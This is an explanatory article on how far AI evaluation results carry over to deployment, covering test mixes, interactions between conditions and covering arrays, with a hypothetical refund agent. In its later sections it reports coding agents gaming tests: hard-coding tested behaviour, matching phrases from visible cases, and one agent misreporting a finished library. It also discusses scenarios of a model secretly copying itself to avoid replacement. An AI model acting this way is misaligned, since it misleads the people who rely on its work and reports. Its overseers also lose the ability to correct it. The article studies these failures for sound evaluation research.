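# How well AI evaluations cover combinations of inputs, tools and deployment contexts

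## What an AI evaluation tests and what deployment adds

In an AI evaluation, or eval, a tester gives an AI system an input, records what it does, and applies a rule to decide how well it did. Developers run evaluations to find faults before release, companies run them to choose a model for a product, and government institutes run them to look for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Most systems tested today are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and can now also operate other software.

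A deployed AI system may have to respond in Hindi, forty messages into a conversation, with access to a payment system and under instructions that a company wrote last week. No test set fully reproduces such conditions, and there is no standard way to determine how far a test result carries over to them. Even the methods for simpler tests are still being developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its draft guidance on automated testing to comment in January 2026, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

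### The parts of an evaluation

The smallest unit of an AI evaluation is the test item, a single question or problem. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items that many testers share. One attempt at an item is called a trial in the glossary of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Testers often run several trials per item because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

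Every trial also has conditions, such as the wording of the instructions, the answer format, how much the model may reason first, and the tools it can use. Small changes to these conditions can greatly affect a score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) mentions that mishandling the hidden marker that opens a text can considerably shift the measured performance of Google's Gemma models. For an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and picks the next step itself, the conditions include the starting state of its environment, such as which files already exist. If a task tells the agent to write a script without naming a folder, but the scorer looks in one particular folder, an agent that can write the script may still fail because it saved the file elsewhere.

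The scorer, or grader, may be a few lines of code, a person, or another language model with a list of criteria. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, and a scorer that checks only the transcript will pass it. A scorer can also fail a good answer. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test item as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

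The final step is to compute an aggregate score, usually the share of items the system got right, which can hide how the failures are distributed. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* described two tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models' performance varied less across repeated attempts at the same question, and more between questions, on the table task than on the logic task. At the extremes, a system scoring 83% could always fail on the same sixth of the questions, or it could fail on any question about one time in six. An operator could route the known bad questions to a person in the first case, but not in the second, because any question might produce a failure.

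### The model and the system built on it

A model is one component of the AI system people use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product. The system may also include tools, filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and a search step that fetches documents for the model to read.

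A model acts through tool calls, which are structured pieces of text that ordinary software reads and carries out. To issue a refund, for example, the model writes the name of a refund function with an order number and an amount, and the software sends the money. The software that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools and carries out its tool calls is called a harness, or scaffold. (An evaluation harness is a separate program that runs the tests and collects the scores.) Anthropic points out that when testers evaluate an agent, they evaluate the model and harness working together.

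The kind of failure depends on the system. In the Singapore institute's examples, a bare model invents a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments processes the wrong refund. Testing the bare model for factual accuracy could detect the first error but not the last, because a model without a payment tool cannot issue refunds.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing whole systems over testing models alone. Developers often do not disclose a system's inner workings, its parts may not be separable, and a score for the bare model does not represent how the product performs. The researchers acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence a test attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a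 calculator. A practical argument for also testing models alone is that one model can go into thousands of products, and its developer cannot test them all. Burnell and colleagues treat targeted tests of ability, which are meant to explain failures, as a complement to end-to-end tests in the actual workflow, which inform the decision to deploy. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is stricter about safety, concluding that nobody can certify a system as safe from tests of the model's direct interface alone.

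Deployment context means everything besides the current request that affects behaviour: the harness, the standing instructions, the conversation history, the users, the system's permissions and any other agents it interacts with. Users can matter more than the model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on planning biological attacks found that differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. The study dates from January 2024 and its models are long out of date, but a test without human participants could not have found this effect.

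### A refund agent with 864 configurations

Anthropic sketches a test of one situation, in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. To pass, the agent must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. Code checks that the database shows the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly.

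We can list some of the conditions that can vary for a hypothetical agent of the same sort that an online shop might run. Each condition is a factor, and each value it can take is a level. The operator is the business that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions.

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Request language | English; Spanish; Hindi; Arabic | 4 |
| Tool set | none; order look-up; look-up and refund payment; look-up, refund payment and email | 4 |
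| Operator instructions | a short general text; the full refund policy; the full policy with a request to keep refunds low | 3 |
| Conversation length | one turn; two to ten turns; more than ten turns | 3 |
| Kind of retrieved document | none; the shop's current policy; text from outside the shop, such as a forwarded email | 3 |
| Manner of the user | calm; insistent | 2 |

A configuration sets each factor to one level. In one configuration, an insistent customer is writing in Hindi, more than ten turns into a conversation with an agent. The agent can look up orders and pay refunds, works under the full policy and has just read a forwarded email. Every combination in the table is possible, so there are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 configurations.

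Suppose the shop chooses its model based on a benchmark of 1,000 single-turn questions in English. Fixing the language and the number of turns limits the benchmark to a twelfth of the grid, even if it varies the other four factors in every possible way. Ordinary question benchmarks don't vary those four. They present a calm question under one short instruction, with no tools and no document, so they cover one configuration out of 864, or about 0.12%. The thousand questions measure that configuration rather well but don't test the other 863.

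Spreading the benchmark's thousand questions across all 864 configurations would give most configurations only one trial, which is weak evidence of how a system behaves when its answers vary from run to run. Running 100 trials per configuration would take 86,400 trials. Adding a seventh factor with two levels, such as whether the customer has an account, would double the number of configurations to 1,728. Testers can choose targets that require fewer tests than the full grid, such as t-way coverage, which counts combinations of only a few factors at a time.

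The figure of 0.12% also exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it weights every configuration equally, while customers use some more often than others. A developer that sells its model to many shops has reason to care about all 864 configurations, but a single shop has already chosen one tool set and one set of instructions, which leaves it 72 (four languages, three lengths, three kinds of document, two manners). If 70% of its requests are calm one-message questions in English with the current policy attached, testing that one configuration covers 70% of its traffic. If the shop's agent can pay refunds, however, the benchmark without tools covers none of the 72.

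Coverage is the share of a stated set of cases that a test has exercised. The set must be stated because, as the example shows, the same test can cover most of the requests but hardly any of the configurations. The test distribution is the mix of inputs and conditions that an evaluation draws its items from. The deployment distribution is the mix that the system encounters in real use.

NIST makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two models can therefore have a statistically significant difference in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers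 far less than deployment, because results on 1,000 English single-turn questions generalize only to similar English single-turn questions.

### Can, how often, never

Whether a gap in coverage matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the results. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes that readers identify which claim a measurement supports, and under which conditions and assumptions, before looking at the score. Three kinds of claim come up often for the refund agent.

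One reproducible example provides most of the evidence needed to claim that *the agent can do X*. If testers get the agent to refund a stranger's order and can reproduce the result, they have shown that it can do so. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the output by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure raises a false alarm. With one false alarm in a hundred, the odds rise a hundredfold. Finding nothing barely changes the odds when the behaviour is rare, however many prompts the testers tried. A "can" claim therefore needs a determined search where the behaviour seems most likely to appear, even if those conditions don't resemble normal use. This asymmetry is also why *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends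 reading results on dangerous capabilities as lower bounds, since a better prompt or harness might draw out more. El Filali and Bedar write that a single correct output "proves nothing", but they are referring to whether a system is dependable.

To support a claim that an agent does X at a certain rate, the test sample has to resemble actual use. An agent that handles 99% of English requests correctly and 80% of Hindi ones scores 97.1% on a test that is nine-tenths English, but 89.5% in a shop where half the requests are in Hindi. Both figures depend on the mix of languages as well as the agent. Kaur makes the same point about harm rates, which depend on the model, the method of drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

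An agent's success rate also depends on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent with a 75% success rate per attempt has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Pass@3 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can try three drafts and keep one that works, while pass^3 is relevant for a shop whose agent must handle three refunds in a row correctly.

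Many rate claims concern a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, rather than its capabilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use a definition of capability under which having more never hurts on a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a refund agent that is too cautious rejects valid claims, and one that is too trusting pays out on false ones. They warn that a single propensity score depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of situations. In their experiments, they modelled which levels of a trait, such as risk aversion, each test item tolerates. They then estimated the trait for models from six families on one benchmark and could use the estimates to predict behaviour on held-out tasks. These results give some reason for optimism that a narrow test can carry over to other tasks when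 the testers know which feature of the situation drives the behaviour.

No number of clean trials can prove that an agent never does X, because some inputs will always be untested, though one counterexample would disprove it. Even testing all 864 configurations wouldn't be enough, because each allows an unlimited number of possible messages. A clean run does give an upper bound on how often the failure occurs under the tested conditions. The Singapore institute advises evaluators to list the failures they will not accept whatever the overall performance, and to fix and retest until none appears. That is sensible, but a clean retest is still only evidence about a rate. A shop that needs "never" can get closer by taking the decision away from the model. If the payment software rejects every refund above 100, the limit depends on a few lines of code that an engineer can check, and not on how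 the model behaves.

### Testing combinations and handling combinations

Compositional testing means trying conditions, skills or components together as well as one at a time. It is easily confused with compositional generalisation, which is a model's ability to succeed on new combinations of parts that it already handles individually.

Suppose the refund agent answers policy questions well in Hindi and pays refunds correctly in English. If its model generalises compositionally, it will also pay refunds correctly in Hindi, even if nobody tested that combination. Otherwise, it may understand the Hindi request but enter the wrong amount in the tool call. The shop can't tell which kind of model it has bought until it tests refund requests in Hindi.

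A failure on the combined test may not be caused by the model. The order database might return Hindi names in a garbled encoding, which would hinder any model and should be fixed in the harness. Compositional testing can therefore show that a combination fails, but tracing the failure to how the model generalises takes a further experiment that holds the surrounding software fixed. Testers could skip most of the 864 configurations if they could infer success on an untested combination from success on its parts, but that inference is only as good as the evidence that the particular model generalises in that way.

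## The inference from a test score to behaviour in use

A shop whose agent failed 2% of its test items may expect it to fail about 2% of its customers. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. The items represent use. The test contains the conditions that customers will create, in roughly the same proportions.
2. The model treats an input alike in test and in use. The same message under the same conditions leads to the same range of behaviour, whether a tester or a customer sends it.
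3. The scorer measures what matters. When it passes an item, the shop would have been satisfied too.
4. The sample is large enough. If the testers drew new items and ran the test again, they would get about the same result.

One false premise can undermine the conclusion, and sometimes two are false at once. The newsletter article *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent made a key-value store (a simple database that saves values and returns them on request) about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored anything. The test values followed a pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer on request. Real users store values that no program can calculate, so the test items did not represent real use. The scorer also checked only the answers,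 because nobody had written down that the database must keep what users give it. Lorica notes that fixing one of these problems would not necessarily have fixed the other.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

The first two premises have a simple mathematical form. For a system that people use under several conditions,

failure rate in use = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of use in that condition) × (failure rate in that condition).

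The failure rate in a test is the same kind of sum, but it uses the test's shares and the failure rates the testers observed. Suppose a refund agent fails 1% of the time in condition A (short requests in English) and 20% of the time in condition B (long conversations in which it reads a forwarded email).

| | Share of A (1% failure) | Share of B (20% failure) | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
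| Test | 95% | 5% | 1.95% |
| Use | 60% | 40% | 8.6% |

The agent fails more than four times as often for customers as it did for the testers, although it behaves identically in both settings. The whole difference of 6.65 percentage points comes from the mix of cases.

The testers can correct this by reweighting, which means multiplying each condition's failure rate by its share of use instead of its share of the test. They need to know the shares in use, which is hard before release, and to have recorded which items belonged to B. Above all, they need to have sampled B. If every test item had come from A, the test would have shown a 1% failure rate but would not have measured the rate in B. The overall rate in use could then be anything from 0.6%, if the agent never fails in B, to 40.6%, if it always does.

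A small sample of B helps only a little. In a test of 1,000 trials, 5% is 50 trials, of which about ten would fail. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in B would run from about 11% to 33%, and the reweighted forecast for use from about 5% to 14%. If the testers suspected in advance that B mattered, they could run 400 of their 1,000 trials on B, which would narrow the forecast to about 7% to 10% at the same cost.

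Reweighting does not correct errors in the second premise. If real customers write more confusing emails than the testers did, the agent might fail 25% of the time in B instead of 20%. The true overall failure rate in use would then be 10.6%, but a perfectly reweighted test would still predict 8.6%. If confusing emails were treated as a separate condition, the error would again be in the mix of conditions, but testers can only reweight conditions they thought to separate.

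### Why narrow tests can predict well

A test does not have to resemble use if its results correlate with results in use. Such correlations were common in an earlier period of machine learning. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on data that differed from it systematically. For photographs, satellite images, wildlife camera pictures and a synthetic task of judging an object's pose, accuracy on the shifted data rose almost linearly with accuracy on the familiar data. This relation held across model designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training, and it was more precise than would be expected from existing theory. It was weaker for some artificially altered images and for a dataset of tissue samples.

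If such a line exists for the shift from test to use, a developer can measure a few models under realistic conditions, fit the line, and then use test scores alone to estimate how other models would perform in use. Suppose one classifier scores 90% on familiar data and 70% on shifted data, and another scores 95% and 78%. A third that scores 92% on familiar data should then score about 73% on shifted data. This estimate requires no further shifted data.

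For language models, results from other models can play a similar role. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured twelve models and model variants from six companies on nine evaluations of behaviour, each divided into many conditions. They then tested how well the other models' average results predicted the conditions in which a given model would do better or worse. On a capability evaluation whose conditions were academic subjects, the correlation was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was 0.89 for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and 0.67 for sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back. A tester with broad results for several models can therefore make a decent guess about where a new one will do worse.

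Other models' results do not predict some kinds of agent behaviour. On one of two evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, the correlation with other models was −0.09. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation on the capability evaluation is specific to the individual model, compared with about 97% on the agentic policy evaluations. They use these figures to rank the evaluations, not as exact quantities, because the figures depend on which models are in the pool. The difference is still large enough to give a useful rule of thumb. Evidence carries over from one model to the next if difficulty lies mainly in the question, as it does with academic subjects, but how a model handles something like a shop's refund policy has to be measured on that model.

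Narrow tests also make the fourth premise easier to satisfy. A developer who has the resources for 50 realistic agent trials might be able to run 10,000 single-turn questions instead, and can repeat them for every new version. A sudden drop in the score is then a good reason to investigate, even if the score is a poor estimate of failures in use.

### Predicting the ranking and predicting the level

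In the classifier example, every model loses between 17 and 20 points when the data shift, but their order stays the same, so a company could choose the best of the three using only the test on unshifted data. That test would not be enough for a company that has promised its customers 90% accuracy, because no model reaches 90% on shifted data. To predict accuracy on shifted data, the company needs the line relating the two scores, which is fitted using shifted data.

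Many disagreements about whether benchmarks "work" are about which of these two predictions someone needs. Ranking is the easier one, but a ranking can still change between the test and use. Suppose a rival to the refund agent above fails 3% of the time in condition A and 5% of the time in condition B. The original agent fails less often than the rival on the 95/5 test mix (1.95% against 3.1%) but more often on the 60/40 mix in use (8.6% against 3.8%). A ranking stays the same under a change of mix if the better model is better in every condition, but it can reverse when models have different strengths.

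The line can also slope downward, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when the data contain both errors and nuisance features, which are properties of the input that have no bearing on the right answer. Choosing the model with the highest test score then means choosing one of the worst for use. The formal proof concerns a simple linear classifier, so it shows that the reversal can occur, but not how often it does in large language models. Anyone relying on the line should check it on the shift that matters to them, with models similar to the ones they want to compare.

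### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same score may also behave differently once conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data but differ elsewhere. They trained models repeatedly and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. The resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test but differed much more on stress tests, such as eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

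These models all have the same ordinary score, so it can't show which of them a developer has. On a plot with familiar accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, they would form a vertical column of points. Accuracy on the line and underspecification are therefore claims about the same plot. The line is useful for a given shift if the column is short, but misleading if it is tall, so someone has to measure the column's height for each shift.

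The wording of a prompt is another source of such differences in language models. A benchmark usually presents its questions in one format, while users write in thousands of formats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite a series of studies in which changing a prompt without altering its meaning led to very different responses. According to those studies, the problem persisted in larger models, after further training, and when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

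Two measurements from 2026 show how much wording can matter, although in both the meaning changed too. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave in certain harmful ways, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. On average, the rates models gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to build a program that turns documents into slides. When they added a recommended design to the instructions, the average quality of the result fell from 29.6 to 7.4 out of 100. The same kind of advice made almost no difference on a PDF translation task (39.2 without it, 40.4 with it). These averages are imprecise because there were only three builds per condition, but someone who had tested only the translation task would have concluded that the advice was harmless.

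Testers can treat format as one more condition in the weighted sum and sample several formats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that this may give an adequate estimate for many tests of capability. They are less hopeful about tests of what a model would choose to do. If a model answers under one phrasing that it would copy itself to another server, and under another that it would not, at least one answer is a false prediction, and their average does not describe any action.

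### From questionnaire answers to the behaviour of agents

Many safety tests are questionnaires of this sort. They give a model a short description of a situation and ask it to judge an action or say what it would do, often by choosing from a list. One benchmark tells the model that it is a babysitter and offers two actions, exposing the child to something potentially lethal or keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model behaves. They identify two premises that a questionnaire needs if it is to measure something as broad as safety:

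- Scaffold-generalization: the model's answers carry over to its behaviour in real situations when it works inside a harness.
- Situation-generalization: its behaviour carries over from some real situations to the other relevant ones.

Both are versions of the premise that a model treats an input the same way in testing and in use, but here the inputs themselves differ. In one of their illustrations, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it will. An agent in that position would instead receive a stream of chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a folder of files and one cheerful email about an upgrade, with nothing to indicate that it had a decision to make. The agent would also act through many small steps instead of picking an option, get feedback after each step, and have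 a harness that helps it remember and plan. The inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing therefore all differ, and the model's answer is informative about the agent only if it holds despite all four differences. As direct evidence that it often doesn't, they cite experiments in which models that refuse harmful requests in chat carry them out when they have tools.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also ask why a model's answers about described situations would carry over to real ones. One possibility is that a description puts the model in the same internal state as the real situation would. Prompt sensitivity and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) both count against this. The other possibility is that the model predicts its own behaviour, which requires it to know what it would do and to report it honestly. But a model's original training data contain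 no record of its own behaviour, because the model did not exist yet, and later training gives it little reason to learn to predict itself. Researchers have found some signs of self-knowledge in models they trained further. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept these results but note that the tasks were much simpler, such as predicting the second character of an answer. They call their overall case preliminary and say that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question.

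A defender of questionnaires can reply that none of this is necessary. A personality questionnaire is useful if people who score high on extraversion behave in a more extraverted way, whatever happens in their heads when they fill it in. Similarly, a model's answers only need to correlate with its behaviour. Some evidence suggests that they do. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Slama and colleagues found that models' stated preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to probability questions to predict their decisions, including in subject areas and framings that the researchers had held out. More capable models were more coherent across settings, so predicting their decisions took less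 information about each setting. If that trend extends to agents, questionnaires could become more informative as models improve.

This reply sets the right standard, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young largely share it. They would accept a questionnaire that proved itself on test cases, for example by detecting models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly, across a range of harnesses and situations. So far, though, direct comparisons between what models report about themselves and what they do have mostly gone badly for self-reports:

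- Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.04 between models' predictions of their own behaviour and their measured behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but the same question about AI agents in general did about as well, at 0.28. The newest and largest models in the study were no better at describing themselves.
- *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour. The raters' judgements were consistent enough to detect a real relationship. They agreed best about how guarded the models were, and on that trait the correlation was −0.14.
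- *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to describe their typical behaviour on everyday agent tasks, in 23 respects and ten times each. The answers only partly matched what the models did.
- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked within individual models and found that agreeing more strongly with a statement did not reliably go with behaving that way. For some models the trend was negative.

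The result for 25 models matters most for the defence because self-reports failed even at ranking, the easier task. However, all four comparisons concern self-description, so they mostly count against the idea that models can predict their own behaviour. They are weaker evidence about questionnaires that put a model into a scenario and record its choice. Another result from Blandfort and Pawar is more relevant to those questionnaires. They generated new scenarios from descriptions of their evaluations and used each model's behaviour in them to predict its behaviour in the original evaluations. The average correlation was only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for an evaluation of harmful behaviour by agents. Evidently, observing a model in a scenario that sounds similar doesn't guarantee a good prediction either.

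A questionnaire can still support a claim about what a model will say in chat, because that is close to what it tests. A claim about an agent with access to a company's payments needs separate evidence that questionnaire answers correspond to what such agents do.

### When the system is built to pass the test

The inference is also weaker when someone uses the test during development. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to build an equivalent in a different programming framework, as a library (a set of parts that other programmers can reuse). The researchers scored each attempt with 222 tests run on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

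In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests while they worked but could not see how the tests were written. One never ran them and scored 161, while the other eleven passed 221 or 222. In seven of those eleven, the agent had built some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. One agent reported a finished component library but had produced a single 1,758-line file and no library. To confirm that pages were bypassing their libraries, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries. Disabling the resizing code in one library left all 29 resizing tests passing, while the same change to a library that its page did use broke twelve of them.

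The tests accurately showed that the agents had made the table behave correctly. But the scorer did not measure whether anyone could reuse the work, which was the point of the request. Four runs scored a perfect 222 with a library that the page did use, so the score couldn't distinguish good deliveries from bad ones. The study covered only two agents and one task, so it can't establish how common this is.

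*AgentSWE* tested a similar problem on a wider range of tasks. In its ten Creation tasks, a coding agent, the builder, receives written requirements and builds another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or analyses databases. The builder can submit the agent up to ten times and get feedback on two visible cases. Wang and colleagues then freeze the finished agent and run it on six unseen cases, which also cover requirements that the visible ones leave out. Five builders attempted all ten tasks. The finished agents from eleven of the 50 runs scored 90 or more out of 100 on the visible cases, but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones.

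The clearest example came from a builder based on Qwen3.6. Its database agent was a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script searched each request for phrases from the two visible cases and ran queries written for them. Its score on those cases rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. On five of the six unseen cases, it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it did not recognise the request. On the sixth, it looked for a table that didn't exist.

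The drop from above 90 to 9.9 does not measure how much an ordinary benchmark overstates performance, because there were only two visible cases, the builders had repeated feedback on them, and the unseen cases were designed to go beyond them. Of 270 trials on unseen cases with a record of what happened, 58% failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the builders, scored the trials that passed.

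Five other tasks in *AgentSWE* give a cleaner comparison because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. Builders had to improve a working agent, and their final versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. The visible cases were representative this time, but they were no longer a fresh sample. Builders had adapted their agents to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs, and the procedure then kept the version that scored highest on them. Each task had only 10 to 50 visible cases, so part of the chosen version's lead was luck. In 19 runs, it was ahead of the runner-up by at most one solved case.

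Adding visible cases helped only up to a point. On two Creation tasks, going from no visible cases to two raised the average score on unseen cases by about 30 points, but going from two to four made no difference on one task and halved the score on the other. Results also depended heavily on chance. When GPT-5.6 Sol built the same addition to a tutoring product three times under identical conditions, the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, with repeated builds in place of random seeds. A good result for one build is therefore weak evidence about the next.

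Even in these results, the visible scores were somewhat informative. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten Creation tasks with a different builder and more time per case. The final scores averaged 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the unseen ones. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between the two was about 0.70, or 0.58 by rank. An agent for answering questions about documents fell only from 98.8 on the visible cases to 81.2 on the unseen ones, while one for proving theorems fell from 100 to 16.7. A customer could have used the visible scores to guess roughly which of the ten agents would work best, but not to predict how well any of them would work.

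## Interactions between conditions and how to count coverage

To forecast failures in use with the weighted sum, testers need a failure rate for every condition, including those that combine several changes. Calculating the combined rates from tests that change one thing at a time would save a lot of work, but it is only safe if the changes don't interact. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

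### When effects add up and when they don't

Suppose the refund agent sometimes promises or pays a refund that the shop's policy forbids. How often it does so depends on whether it has a payment tool and whether its context is long, meaning it has a lot of text to read at once.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| No payment tool | 1% | 2% |
| Payment tool | 2% | 30% |

The tool and the long context each raise the rate from 1% to 2% on their own. With both, the rate would be 3% if their effects added and 4% if they multiplied. The actual rate is 30%, far above either prediction, so the two interact.

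Suppose an agent issues a forbidden refund in 1% of trials, and either a long context or a tool alone raises that to 2%. With both present, adding the effects predicts a 3% failure rate and multiplying them predicts 4%. Testers report an interaction when the observed rate differs from their prediction, so at either 3% or 4%, two testers using different rules would disagree. The appropriate rule depends on how the failures arise. If the tool and the long context cause failures by separate routes, their effects roughly add. But a forbidden refund might take two steps, where the agent first misreads the policy and then acts on the misreading. If the long context doubles the chance of the first step and the tool doubles the chance of the second, the effects multiply. Testers rarely know which case applies, so a report of an interaction should say whether it was measured on an additive or multiplicative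 scale. The choice matters little in practice when the effect is large. A tester couldn't distinguish 3% from 4% in 100 trials, but 30 failures would far exceed both predictions.

An interaction is a pattern in the four rates, regardless of how often each cell of the table occurs. A change in the mix of inputs alters those frequencies but leaves the rates the same.

Interactions make the mix of conditions matter more. Suppose half of all requests involve the payment tool and half involve a long context. If the two never coincide, the overall failure rate is 2%. If they always coincide, half the requests fail at a rate of 1% and half at 30%, for an overall rate of 15.5%. A test could match real use on each factor separately and still understate failures almost eightfold. Reweighting can't correct this if the test never sampled requests with both conditions. If the combined rate were 3% instead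 of 30%, as adding the two separate increases predicts, the overall rate would be 2% in either case.

### Counting combinations

A t-way combination picks t of the factors and one level for each, so "Hindi with more than ten turns" is a two-way combination. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define coverage as a fraction:

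t-way coverage of a test set = (valid t-way combinations that appear in the set) ÷ (all valid t-way combinations).

The word "valid" excludes combinations that can't occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a system with 36 combinations of operating system, browser, network and database. A rule about which parts work together removes two of them.

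All 864 configurations of the refund agent are possible. Language and tool set have four values each, so they form 16 two-way combinations, and the other 14 pairs of factors bring the total to 149. Counted the same way, there are 617 three-way combinations. Each test covers 15 two-way combinations and 20 three-way combinations. The ordinary benchmark tests only one configuration, so it covers 0.12% of the configurations, 10% of the two-way combinations and 3% of the three-way combinations.

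A covering array is a table with one row per test and one column per factor, in which every valid t-way combination of levels appears in at least one row. If no combinations are excluded, the array needs at least as many rows as there are combinations of levels for the t factors with the most levels. The refund agent needs at least 16 tests for two-way coverage, because each test contains only one of the 16 pairs of language and tool set. Three-way coverage needs at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests.

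Sixteen tests are also enough for two-way coverage, as the array below shows. "Low refunds" stands for the full policy with a request to keep refunds low. Each tool set marked with a plus includes the tools before it, and cells marked "any" can take any level.

| Test | Language | Tools | Instructions | Turns | Document | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | none | short | 1 | none | calm |
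| 2 | English | look-up | full | 11+ | any | calm |
| 3 | English | + refund | low refunds | any | policy | insistent |
| 4 | English | + email | any | 2–10 | outside | insistent |
| 5 | Spanish | none | full | 2–10 | policy | calm |
| 6 | Spanish | look-up | short | any | outside | insistent |
| 7 | Spanish | + refund | any | 11+ | none | insistent |
| 8 | Spanish | + email | low refunds | 1 | any | insistent |
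| 9 | Hindi | none | low refunds | 11+ | outside | calm |
| 10 | Hindi | look-up | any | 1 | policy | calm |
| 11 | Hindi | + refund | short | 2–10 | any | calm |
| 12 | Hindi | + email | full | any | none | insistent |
| 13 | Arabic | none | any | any | any | insistent |
| 14 | Arabic | look-up | low refunds | 2–10 | none | insistent |
| 15 | Arabic | + refund | full | 1 | outside | insistent |
| 16 | Arabic | + email | short | 11+ | policy | calm |

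Test 1, the ordinary benchmark, covers 15 pairs. A second test that changed only the language, to Hindi, would repeat ten of those pairs and add five. Test 14 shares only the missing document with test 1, so all 15 of its pairs are new. Tests 15 and 16 each repeat one earlier pair and add 14, bringing the total to 58 after four tests. The gains shrink as fewer pairs remain. Test 13 is included only to cover two pairs, no tools with Arabic and no tools with an insistent customer.

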